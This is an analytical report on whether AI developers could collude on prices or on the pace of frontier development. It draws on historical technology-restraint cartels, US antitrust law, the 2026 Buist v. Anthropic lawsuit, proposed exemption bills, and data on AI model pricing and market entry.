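These findings suggest that a price cartel among AI developers would be short-lived, but little of the evidence comes from industries that resemble AI. About 40% of the 81 recent cartels were in chemicals, and none sold final consumer goods. Even DRAM technology changed more slowly than AI models do. Cartels in fast-moving industries may be missing from the samples because they seldom form or soon collapse, or because they are harder to detect when costs and prices are already changing quickly.

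## Agreements to hold back technology, and how the law has treated them

Most cartels fix prices or divide up markets. A few groups of firms have instead agreed on how good their products should be or how soon to improve them, and these agreements are the closest precedents for a joint slowdown in AI. They are also evidence against the view of Ivaldi and colleagues that firms are very unlikely to collude on research.

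### Light bulbs that lasted 1,000 hours

In December 1924, most of the world's large light-bulb makers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, signed an agreement in Geneva and set up a Swiss company called Phoebus to run it. They divided markets, set sales quotas and shared patents. They also agreed that an ordinary household bulb should last 1,000 hours, at a time when many lasted 1,500 to 2,000. General Electric, the largest American maker, did not sign but took part through foreign affiliates, probably because of American antitrust law.

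The limit was easy to check. Factories regularly sent sample bulbs to a central laboratory in Switzerland, and a factory whose bulbs lasted much longer or shorter than the standard paid a fine. The media historian Markus Krajewski, who worked from company records, found that the average life of a bulb fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34. Some members got round the limit by designing bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than their customers' supply, which made the bulbs last longer.

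The cartel's defenders can point to a real trade-off, because a cooler filament lasts longer but turns less of the electricity into light. As a rule of thumb, running a bulb at 5% below its rated voltage doubles its life, but getting the same light then takes about 10% more electricity. A 60-watt bulb uses 60 kilowatt-hours in 1,000 hours, so at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour the extra 10% costs 30 cents. Doubling the bulb's life saves half the price of a bulb over the same period, so the longer-lasting bulb is the better buy only if bulbs cost more than 60 cents.

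Britain's monopolies commission concluded in 1951 that any standard life for light bulbs had to be a compromise. But that is a better reason for publishing a standard than for letting a cartel fine factories whose bulbs lasted too long, since customers who preferred longer-lasting bulbs could have chosen them.

The members meant the agreement to last until 1955. By the early 1930s, General Electric's main patents were expiring, and cheap Japanese bulbs and a Swedish cooperative were taking business from the cartel. The Second World War ended the agreement after about 15 years.

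### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

In January 1969, the US Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had had an agreement since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They shared the relevant patents without charge, so none could gain a lasting lead by solving the problem first, and they agreed to announce and install new devices at the same time. According to the government, they could have fitted a device that captures engine fumes to all their 1962 models, but agreed to wait until 1963 to do so outside California.

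Outside suppliers weakened the arrangement. The carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent companies, and that approval made exhaust controls compulsory for 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own devices.

The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine, but promised to license their patents to others and not to act together to delay pollution controls. Farmers later sued for compensation for smog damage to their crops. An appeals court held that they could not claim it because their loss did not come from paying for a product in a less competitive market.

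The German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group later reached a similar understanding about diesel engines. Their engineers met regularly between June 2009 and October 2014. The companies' cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. More AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, so each knew that its rivals would not try to sell cars much cleaner than the law required.

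The German companies had no laboratory or fines to enforce their understanding. They may not have needed them, since a tank is hard to change once engineers have designed the car and easy to measure once the car is on sale. The understanding ended three years before European Commission inspectors first visited the companies, so the investigation did not end it. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million under the leniency programme.

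This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, and the Commission reduced the fines because the question was new. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful, such as standardising the AdBlue filler neck and developing dosing software together.

European law sometimes allows rivals to agree to withdraw products. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement among the makers of over 90% of Europe's washing machines to stop selling the least energy-efficient ones. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

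Phoebus and the carmakers held back technology for between five and 16 years. Each agreement limited something easy to measure, such as hours of use, an installation date or the size of a tank. AI developers have no agreed unit of model capability, so they would find a breach harder to define.

AI may also differ from the car cases in that holding back technology could serve the public interest. Weaker pollution controls harmed people who never bought the cars, whereas AI developers argue that slower development would protect people outside the market. The car cases show that firms can hold back technology together, but they are poor evidence on whether doing so could ever benefit the public.

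### When American law allows rivals to coordinate

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade but does not apply to companies that act independently. If one developer delays a model and its rivals each decide to delay theirs too, none of them has broken this law.

Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers who sue have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct, before they can demand the companies' internal documents. One such fact is a decision that would make no business sense unless rivals did the same. An AI developer that slows down alone loses customers, so a slowdown by several developers at once could look suspicious. Rivals can also reach an agreement through a go-between, so an outside evaluator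 would have to avoid becoming one.

Courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal outright, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that its terms were reasonable.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The customers first have to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The customers can still win if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

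A joint slowdown could fall on either side of this line. It resembles a limit on output, but it restricts the quality and timing of new models, not the amount each developer sells. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways developers could cooperate, including agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, testing each other's models, and sharing reports of accidents. The last two are much easier to defend because they don't require any company to offer its customers less.

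Safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous designs. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not justify their rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

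Companies can still argue that a safety standard makes competition work better, for instance by helping customers compare products they could not judge for themselves. AI developers could defend a shared safety test this way. But the main argument for pacing is that the race itself is dangerous, which is very close to the argument the engineers lost.

Judges also have reason to be wary, because rivals have used safety as a pretext. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with 230 recruits. They wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the association's safety code, and won by 394 votes to 390.

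### The lawsuit over the 2026 slowdown

Subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, claiming that a slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act on behalf of paying subscribers across the United States. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the customers' loss).

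Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay proposing a slowdown as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

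The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' own remarks show they knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company did not need to wait for one, and a day later its policy chief said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But a careful company would also ask for permission before doing anything unlawful, and the work may have involved only joint testing or similar cooperation.

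The plaintiffs may find it hardest to show what the companies agreed to do. A company can endorse a slowdown without promising to delay a particular model until rivals delay theirs. Public statements can still support a case. In 2015, passengers accused four US airlines of using public talk of "capacity discipline" to limit the number of seats. Two of the airlines settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing.

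As customers, the subscribers are better placed to claim damages than the farmers who sued the carmakers, but they have to show a loss. They sued only six days after Amodei's essay appeared, which left little time for any agreement to delay a model. They would also need to estimate when better models would have arrived without an agreement. An injunction may be easier to obtain, because it requires only a threatened loss.

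American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for legislation that would reduce competition. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs don't object to the developers asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He disagrees with the developers more about who should decide how to respond to the danger than about the danger itself.

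None of the four companies immediately answered a request for comment on 19 September. As of early December 2026, there was no known formal response to the claims and no known ruling.

### Guidance and waivers

Companies that want to coordinate on safety can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion, on whether the agency would be likely to challenge their plan. In 2014 the two agencies also issued a general statement that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Such guidance is quick to issue and easy to change, but it does not bind the courts or stop customers from suing.

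In a 2024 submission to the US government, Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination, according to Felstead. That year, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left companies with less guidance.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities, but thought that guidance would help. One argued that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that the *Professional Engineers* ruling may forbid them to try. Another wanted binding regulation instead, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe on their own. The group was small and the Chamber did not identify who gave which answer, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than for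 its tally of opinions.

Some lawyers think the law already gives AI companies enough room to cooperate on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Defense Production Act might help. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the government would have to want such an agreement.

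Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government would permit these conversations but would not have to take part. An agency can promise not to sue developers, but only Congress can take away customers' right to sue. A new waiver that protected developers from cases like *Buist* would therefore require legislation.

### Bills to allow a joint slowdown

Members of Congress had drafted such legislation before Amodei's essay. In June, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an exemption as part of the annual defence bill. In July, Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) proposed a broader one. Both would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as models helping people build weapons or humans losing control of AI, and jointly delay training or releasing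 models.

| | Latta's House amendment | Schiff and Banks's Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it would allow | Exchanging information and assistance to coordinate a delay or limit | Entering into agreements to delay or limit AI |
| Whom companies must notify first | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who has to prove that the purpose was security | The companies | The companies |
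| When the government could seek to stop them | If it decides that they are acting in bad faith or restraining competition unreasonably | If they cannot prove their purpose, or if the plan would probably increase security risks overall |

Under either text, companies would have to give notice but would not need approval. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a new model was late. Both texts rule out using information sharing to fix prices, but neither repeats this restriction for joint delays.

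The main safeguard requires the companies to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing security risks, with no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct serving any other purpose. This could make the exemption narrower than it looks. A plaintiff could quote Amodei's remark that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage as evidence of a second purpose. A company would have to persuade a court that protecting its profits was only a side effect.

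Google and a health-sector security group have endorsed the Senate bill (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Its sponsors present it as a way to combat threats such as distillation attacks, in which foreign rivals use a model's answers to train a copy (Office of Senator Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill would permit both information sharing about such attacks and a joint slowdown, but supporters of information sharing don't necessarily support a slowdown.

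Opposition grew once the developers began to discuss a slowdown openly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption allowed the established companies to stop competing with each other.

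Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, also rejected an exemption, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Cruz said that companies that believed they were about to destroy the world should simply stop. That is a fair reply to a company that could end the danger by itself, but it doesn't answer the developers' argument that if one company stopped, its rivals would keep going.

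Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but propose a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

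No antitrust exemption is known to have taken effect. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. In September, however, the *Buist* plaintiffs wrote that Congress had enacted no exemption. The Senate sent Schiff and Banks's separate bill to its Judiciary Committee in July.

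### Less stable, or only less open?

Agreements to hold back technology can last for years despite legal risk. By the government's account, the American carmakers' arrangement lasted 16 years, and it was illegal if the allegations were true. The German carmakers kept theirs going for five years even though a leniency programme gave each of them a reason to confess. General Electric's indirect role in Phoebus suggests that a company may respond to legal risk by hiding its part in an arrangement instead of leaving it.

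These examples probably overstate how well restraint survives, because an agreement that lawyers prevented or that collapsed at once would leave little record. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became much more likely to end after 1995, when leniency programmes spread, which suggests that legal risk can also make restraint less stable.

Expected damages would make restraint harder for AI developers to sustain. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, restraint survives if rivals notice a breach within six months. Suppose each month of the agreement also adds $2 million to the damages that every member expects to pay, including one that is secretly cheating. Rivals would then have to notice within three months. Damages of $4 million a month would reduce a developer's monthly earnings from holding back from $10 million to $6 million, the same as it earns once everyone races.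 Restraint would then fail however quickly rivals noticed a breach.

The law can also slow the detection of breaches. If lawyers advised developers not to share evaluators' findings, and rivals took eight months instead of three to notice a breach, restraint would fail in this example even if nobody expected to pay damages.

Rivals can watch each other's published prices without talking, but they cannot see each other's training runs. If agreements are banned, firms may therefore still restrain price competition, only less openly, but any restraint on the pace of development is more likely to be unstable.

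It also falls most heavily on developers that coordinate in public. The *Buist* plaintiffs built their case from public statements, and companies that reached the same understanding privately would have given them much less to quote. This gives developers a reason to say less about their plans, even though outsiders need to know those plans to judge whether a slowdown serves safety or profit.

Developers could avoid some of the legal risk if each made its own public promise and let an evaluator publish whether it had kept that promise. But the promises would be lawful only if each developer decided independently to make its own, and any developer could withdraw its promise without breaking an agreement.

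## Prices, entry and leadership in the AI model market

AI developers publish most of their prices, so restraint on price should be easier to spot than restraint on pace. Businesses usually pay by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. They pay more per token for the text a model writes (output) than for the text they send it (input). Whether these prices are falling depends on whether one tracks a fixed level of ability or the best model each company has on sale.

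### Two price series that move differently

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

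The price of achieving a given score falls fastest when models first reach it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may be able to charge a premium for a new ability only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other measures show smaller falls. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that a quality-adjusted index of language model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Epoch's figure is larger partly because it tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while the OECD's index covers the whole market.

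The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running frontier models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. List prices for Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models rose in mid-2026, then fell by a fifth.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | – |
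| 9 June | Anthropic's Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Rise: twice the price of Opus 4.8 |
| Early September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | Rise: 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and equal to Fable |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Cut of 20% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | Cut of 20%, again equal to Fable |

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the company's price list for late May, listed Opus 4.8 first. Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026) gives Opus 4.8's price as half of Fable 5's, and Apidog, a software company, gives Fable 5's launch date and price. The September prices come from Popular AI's *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The November prices come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The table covers only two companies, so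 it can't show whether Google or SpaceXAI led or followed any of these moves.

In both price rises, the company added a stronger, more expensive model without raising the price of an existing one, so customers could keep using a cheaper model. Something similar seems to have happened across the market in earlier years. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that models that were the best available in 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, while the average price customers paid per token hardly changed because they kept moving to better models.

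Companies made deeper cuts below the top of the range. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of its predecessor. It also released a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output. OpenAI credited the cuts to more efficient ways of running models and reusing stored text (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic's mid-range price fell from $5 and $25 for Opus 5 to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, which is also what Meta charges for Muse Wonder.

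### Why equal list prices can mislead

Three pairs of rival models have had the same list prices, which looks suspicious, but customers also pay for text that a model has stored and reads again, and those prices differed. In early November GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both charged $10 per million new input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but a million stored tokens cost $1 on Astra and 25 cents on Fable. A job with a million new input tokens, ten million stored ones and 100,000 tokens of output therefore cost $25 on Astra and $17.50 on Fable. After both companies cut prices that month, it cost $16 and $14. These figures exclude charges for storing the text, which would narrow the gap.

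Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. On a test of whether AI-written code is good enough to use in real projects, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task on one of its settings. Opus 5.5 at its highest setting scored nearly the same but cost $12.82 per task, even though its price per token is half that of Fable 5.2. A company could lower the cost of a task without changing its list price by making its model use fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens. The OECD points out that the cost of using AI may rise even if the price per token falls, because agents use far more tokens per task than a simple chat does.

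List prices also leave out private deals. Anthropic distinguishes promotional prices from list prices in its price list, and large customers may negotiate their own terms. Stigler would have expected any undercutting to happen in private deals, where rivals can't see it.

### The Chinese price war of May 2024

The clearest price war among AI developers so far broke out in China. In early May 2024, DeepSeek, then a little-known company funded by a hedge fund, released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, far below what its larger rivals charged. On 15 May, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced input for its main model for businesses at 0.8 yuan. Six days later, Alibaba cut the input price of one of its models from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent made a small model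 free the next day.

A newcomer with cheaper technology started this price war, as Dow did in the bromine industry. The established companies need not have had an earlier understanding on prices for this to happen. Their prices were high before the war, but prices would probably have been high even without an understanding, because the industry was new and had few sellers and high costs.

Prices then moved in both directions. Alibaba cut the price of a model that reads images by up to 85% at the end of 2024. DeepSeek sold its next large model, V3, at V2's price during a launch offer, then charged 2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output from February 2025. In early September 2025, soon after updating the model, it raised these prices to 4 and 12 yuan. At the end of that month it cut them to 2 and 3 yuan when it released a new version that processed long texts more cheaply. Prices rose in steps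 and fell suddenly, so the pattern only looks a little like an Edgeworth cycle, in which prices fall in steps and rise suddenly.

In 2025 the Chinese government campaigned against price wars and other forms of "involution", its term for competition so intense that nobody gains from it. The campaign mainly targeted industries such as electric cars, solar panels and food delivery. A revised competition law that took effect that October bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. It would not have stopped the AI price cuts of 2024, because the AI companies were pricing their own products. An older law does ban selling below cost to drive out competitors. If officials enforced it strictly against AI developers, it could keep prices from falling below cost, even without an agreement between them.

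### New sellers and short-lived leaders

The number of companies that make or serve AI models has grown quickly.

| What was counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models (OECD) | 9 in January 2024 | 47 in April 2026 |
| Language models in active use (OECD) | 22 in January 2024 | 453 in April 2026 |
| Companies whose models customers could buy (Demirer and colleagues) | 43 in early 2025 | 85 in December 2025 |
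| Companies that run models for customers (Demirer and colleagues) | 27 in early 2025 | 90 in late 2025 |

Most entrants are far from the frontier, so the OECD also counts the developers that offer the best quality available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years. The eight include large technology companies and AI specialists from the United States and China. A developer usually stays in this group for only a few months before another model offers better quality at the same price.

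Turnover of this kind should make collusion harder, especially when rivals react slowly. Suppose a developer stays in the leading group for four months on average, and loses all its profit when it drops out. If rivals take a month to answer a price cut, the chance of displacement is about 25% per period, which is above the 20% limit for collusion among five firms. If they take a week, the chance is only about 6% per period, and a discount factor of 0.85 is enough to sustain collusion. OpenAI's new model matched Anthropic's November price after eight days.

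The assumption that a displaced developer loses everything is also too strong. At some point in 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The lead passed among the same few companies, and one that fell behind could expect to regain it with its next model. Individual models were replaced much faster than companies. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had a combined share of only 20% four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier.

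The OECD acknowledges that shares of the whole market are hard to establish. OpenRouter's figures exclude subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT and purchases that businesses make directly from developers. Developers whose models are similar in quality don't necessarily have similar sales. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI was well ahead in users and revenue, although its best model was only barely better than its rivals'.

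### The open-weight fringe

Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, and some popular models have more than 20 sellers. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones that do equally well on tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so a developer can't keep an advantage for long without improving its models.

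Yet open models accounted for less than 30% of the tokens used on OpenRouter. Their share grew until August 2025 and then declined. Most customers were evidently willing to pay several times as much for something the test scores don't capture, such as reliability or ease of use. A high price is therefore not, on its own, evidence of collusion, because a company whose customers see no good substitute can charge well above cost without help from its rivals.

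*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models how a closed developer should respond to a cheap open model. In its analysis, customers with simple needs switch to the open model and those with demanding needs stay. The closed developer does best to cut its mid-range prices, where customers are most tempted to leave. OpenAI did almost exactly this in September 2026, when it halved the price of its mid-range model and left its best model at $10 and $50.

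The fringe may put less pressure on the leaders than the 90% gap suggests. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leaders' own small models are getting cheaper so fast that open models are less of a threat. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI also reports that the best closed models pulled ahead of open ones again in 2025, after the quality gap had almost disappeared the year before (Stanford HAI, 2026). If the gap keeps widening, the leaders could raise the price of their best models further before customers switched to open ones.

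### How easily do customers switch?

Forlini (2026) writes in the press article *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that professionals seem quick to change models to save money if the quality holds up. She cites a report that OpenAI's coding product had been gaining on Anthropic's because it was cheaper.

The usage data suggest more loyalty. In any month, about half of firms used only one model, and most of those that used several gave more than 90% of their work to one of them. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mostly drew use from older versions of Sonnet. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes more generally that a new model rarely takes much business from other developers.

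Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond when one of several companies that run the same model changes its price for a day. A 1% cut raised that company's sales by slightly more than 1%. If sales rise by 1.1% for each 1% cut, a seller that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens but takes in only 1% more money. That extra money would not cover the cost of serving the extra tokens unless that cost was tiny. Undercutting would then be unprofitable, and high prices would be easy to maintain whether or not the sellers had an understanding.

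That conclusion is probably too strong. A customer has little reason to rewrite its software over one day's price difference but may well do so over a lasting one. The usage data also end in 2025, before the largest price gaps between the leading companies' mid-range models appeared. Switching may be slow from week to week but considerable over a year. If so, a developer that cut its price would gain customers gradually, and its rivals would have time to respond.

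### Scarce chips and shared interests

Scarce computing capacity and high training costs could help developers keep prices up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The shortage gives developers less to gain from undercutting one another, though it also weakens the threat of retaliation against those that do. Training costs keep the number of frontier developers small, but a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong incentive to sell more of it if it has spare chips.

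Investments and supply contracts also tie developers to one another. Korinek and Vipra report that Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini.

The cloud companies also sell their rivals' models. According to the tracker *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5.2 the day after its release, at Anthropic's prices of $8 and $40. Amazon and Microsoft also sell GPT-6.2 Astra at OpenAI's price. Sellers of a popular open model compete on price, but customers who want Claude can't buy it for less elsewhere.

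These ties weaken the incentive to undercut rivals. Suppose Google earned $5 from a customer who used Gemini and $2 from one who used Claude through its cloud. Persuading a customer to switch from Claude to Gemini would then earn Google an extra $3, instead of the $5 it would gain without the tie. A price war would also cost Google more, because it would lose income from Claude as well as Gemini.

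Reselling could also help a cloud company monitor its rivals, because it can see at least part of the sales of any rival whose models it carries. Whether that information reaches the people who set prices for the cloud company's own models depends on contracts and internal rules that outsiders can't inspect. But reselling also helps competition, because customers can easily switch between Claude, GPT and an open model within the same cloud account.

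### Will a few companies end up with the market?

When Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had made better models than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Such pricing is close to the textbook case in which rivals with identical products compete the price down to cost.

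The leading companies' models have since become even closer in quality. In a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, the gap between first and fourth place fell from 54 points in November 2024 to 22 in March 2026. With a 22-point gap, people would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth company's about 53% of the time. They would prefer the answer from DeepSeek, in sixth place, to the leader's about 39% of the time. Stanford HAI concludes that companies must now compete more on cost, reliability and skill in particular fields.

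Korinek and Vipra nevertheless expect strong pressure towards concentration. Training a model is a large one-time cost, while serving another customer costs little, so the largest seller can spread the training cost over the most customers. A company with many users also collects more data to improve its product with. The OECD adds that AI may help to build its own successors, which would favour whoever is already ahead. It is most concerned about the companies that supply AI developers with chips and cloud computing. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market.

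Both views fit the evidence because they mostly concern different parts of the industry. The signs of competition come from models, where the leader changes every few months, while the signs of concentration come from chips and data centres, where leadership is more stable. A cloud company that owns data centres could eventually favour its own models over those it resells. If that left two or three frontier developers instead of five, tacit collusion would become much more plausible, because in both theory and experiments it is far easier in very small groups.

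The number of companies near the top grew from 2023 to 2026 despite the same economies of scale, which is the main evidence against this outlook. But investors paid for much of that entry. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Few newcomers could match that spending if investors became more cautious.

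### Looking for a cartel or a cycle

One episode between June and November 2026 could look like tacit collusion. Anthropic introduced prices of $10 and $50, OpenAI adopted the same prices in September, and both companies kept them at that high level for about two months. Anthropic then cut its prices, and OpenAI matched the cut. We would expect this pattern if tacit collusion had begun to break down.

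Close competitors would also behave this way. A developer that launches a model of similar quality can hardly charge much more than its rival, and has no reason to charge much less if its chips are already busy. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic in November, since it may have set its price before Anthropic announced its own.

The November cuts only partly match Green and Porter's account of a price war. As in their model, Anthropic cut its price after disappointing sales. A filing for its planned share listing showed that growth had slowed in the third quarter. But firms in the model cannot tell why they are losing sales, whereas OpenAI's lower mid-range prices were public. The response was also mild. To punish a cheat, colluding firms would need to cut prices far enough to hurt it, and a 20% cut may not hurt at all when costs are falling fast. A later return to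 $10 for models of the same quality would fit the theory better.

Edgeworth cycles fit worse. In such a cycle, OpenAI would have priced slightly below $8 instead of matching it. The price rises of June and September both came with new and better models, though they resemble the jump that begins a new cycle in that one company led and another followed. The table contains no sharp price rise for an unchanged model. DeepSeek raised the price of an existing model in February 2025, but only because a launch offer ended as announced.

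Cheaper technology can explain most of the falling prices without either theory, and it can also hide a growing profit margin. Suppose a developer sells a million output tokens for $50 and spends $25 producing them. If better chips and software cut the cost to $12.50 and the developer lowers its price to $40, customers pay 20% less, but the developer's profit per million tokens rises from $25 to $27.50. Two developers that did this together could be competing less than before. Conversely, a developer that kept its price steady while using more computing power for each answer would be offering customers a better deal than its listed price suggests.

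Research on this market has concentrated on prices, entry and use. Demirer and colleagues document six facts about it, but neither those facts nor the OECD's indicators include a measure of how far prices exceed costs. Without one, researchers can't tell from falling or matching prices whether companies are colluding. With a test like the one Bresnahan used for cars, they could check whether a model's price falls when another company releases a close substitute, and whether it falls less when the model's own developer releases one. They would also need the prices that large customers actually pay and a rough estimate of the cost of serving them. Anthropic's share listing should help them estimate costs, because a listed company has to publish regular accounts.

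## The attempt to slow frontier AI development in 2026

AI model prices show at most faint signs of restraint. Restraint on the pace of development is easier to find, because the leading developers publicly called for it in 2026. Years earlier, they had written down how they would respond if a rival was more careful or less careful than they were.

### Promises with exceptions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. Later safety policies mostly dealt instead with rivals that take too few precautions.

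In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic committed to stop training stronger models if it lacked the safeguards they required. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A revision in October 2024 added a much wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge how large that risk was and press the American government to regulate.

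Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted similar clauses in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers used similar ones. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say so publicly and judge that the adjustment would not add much to the danger.

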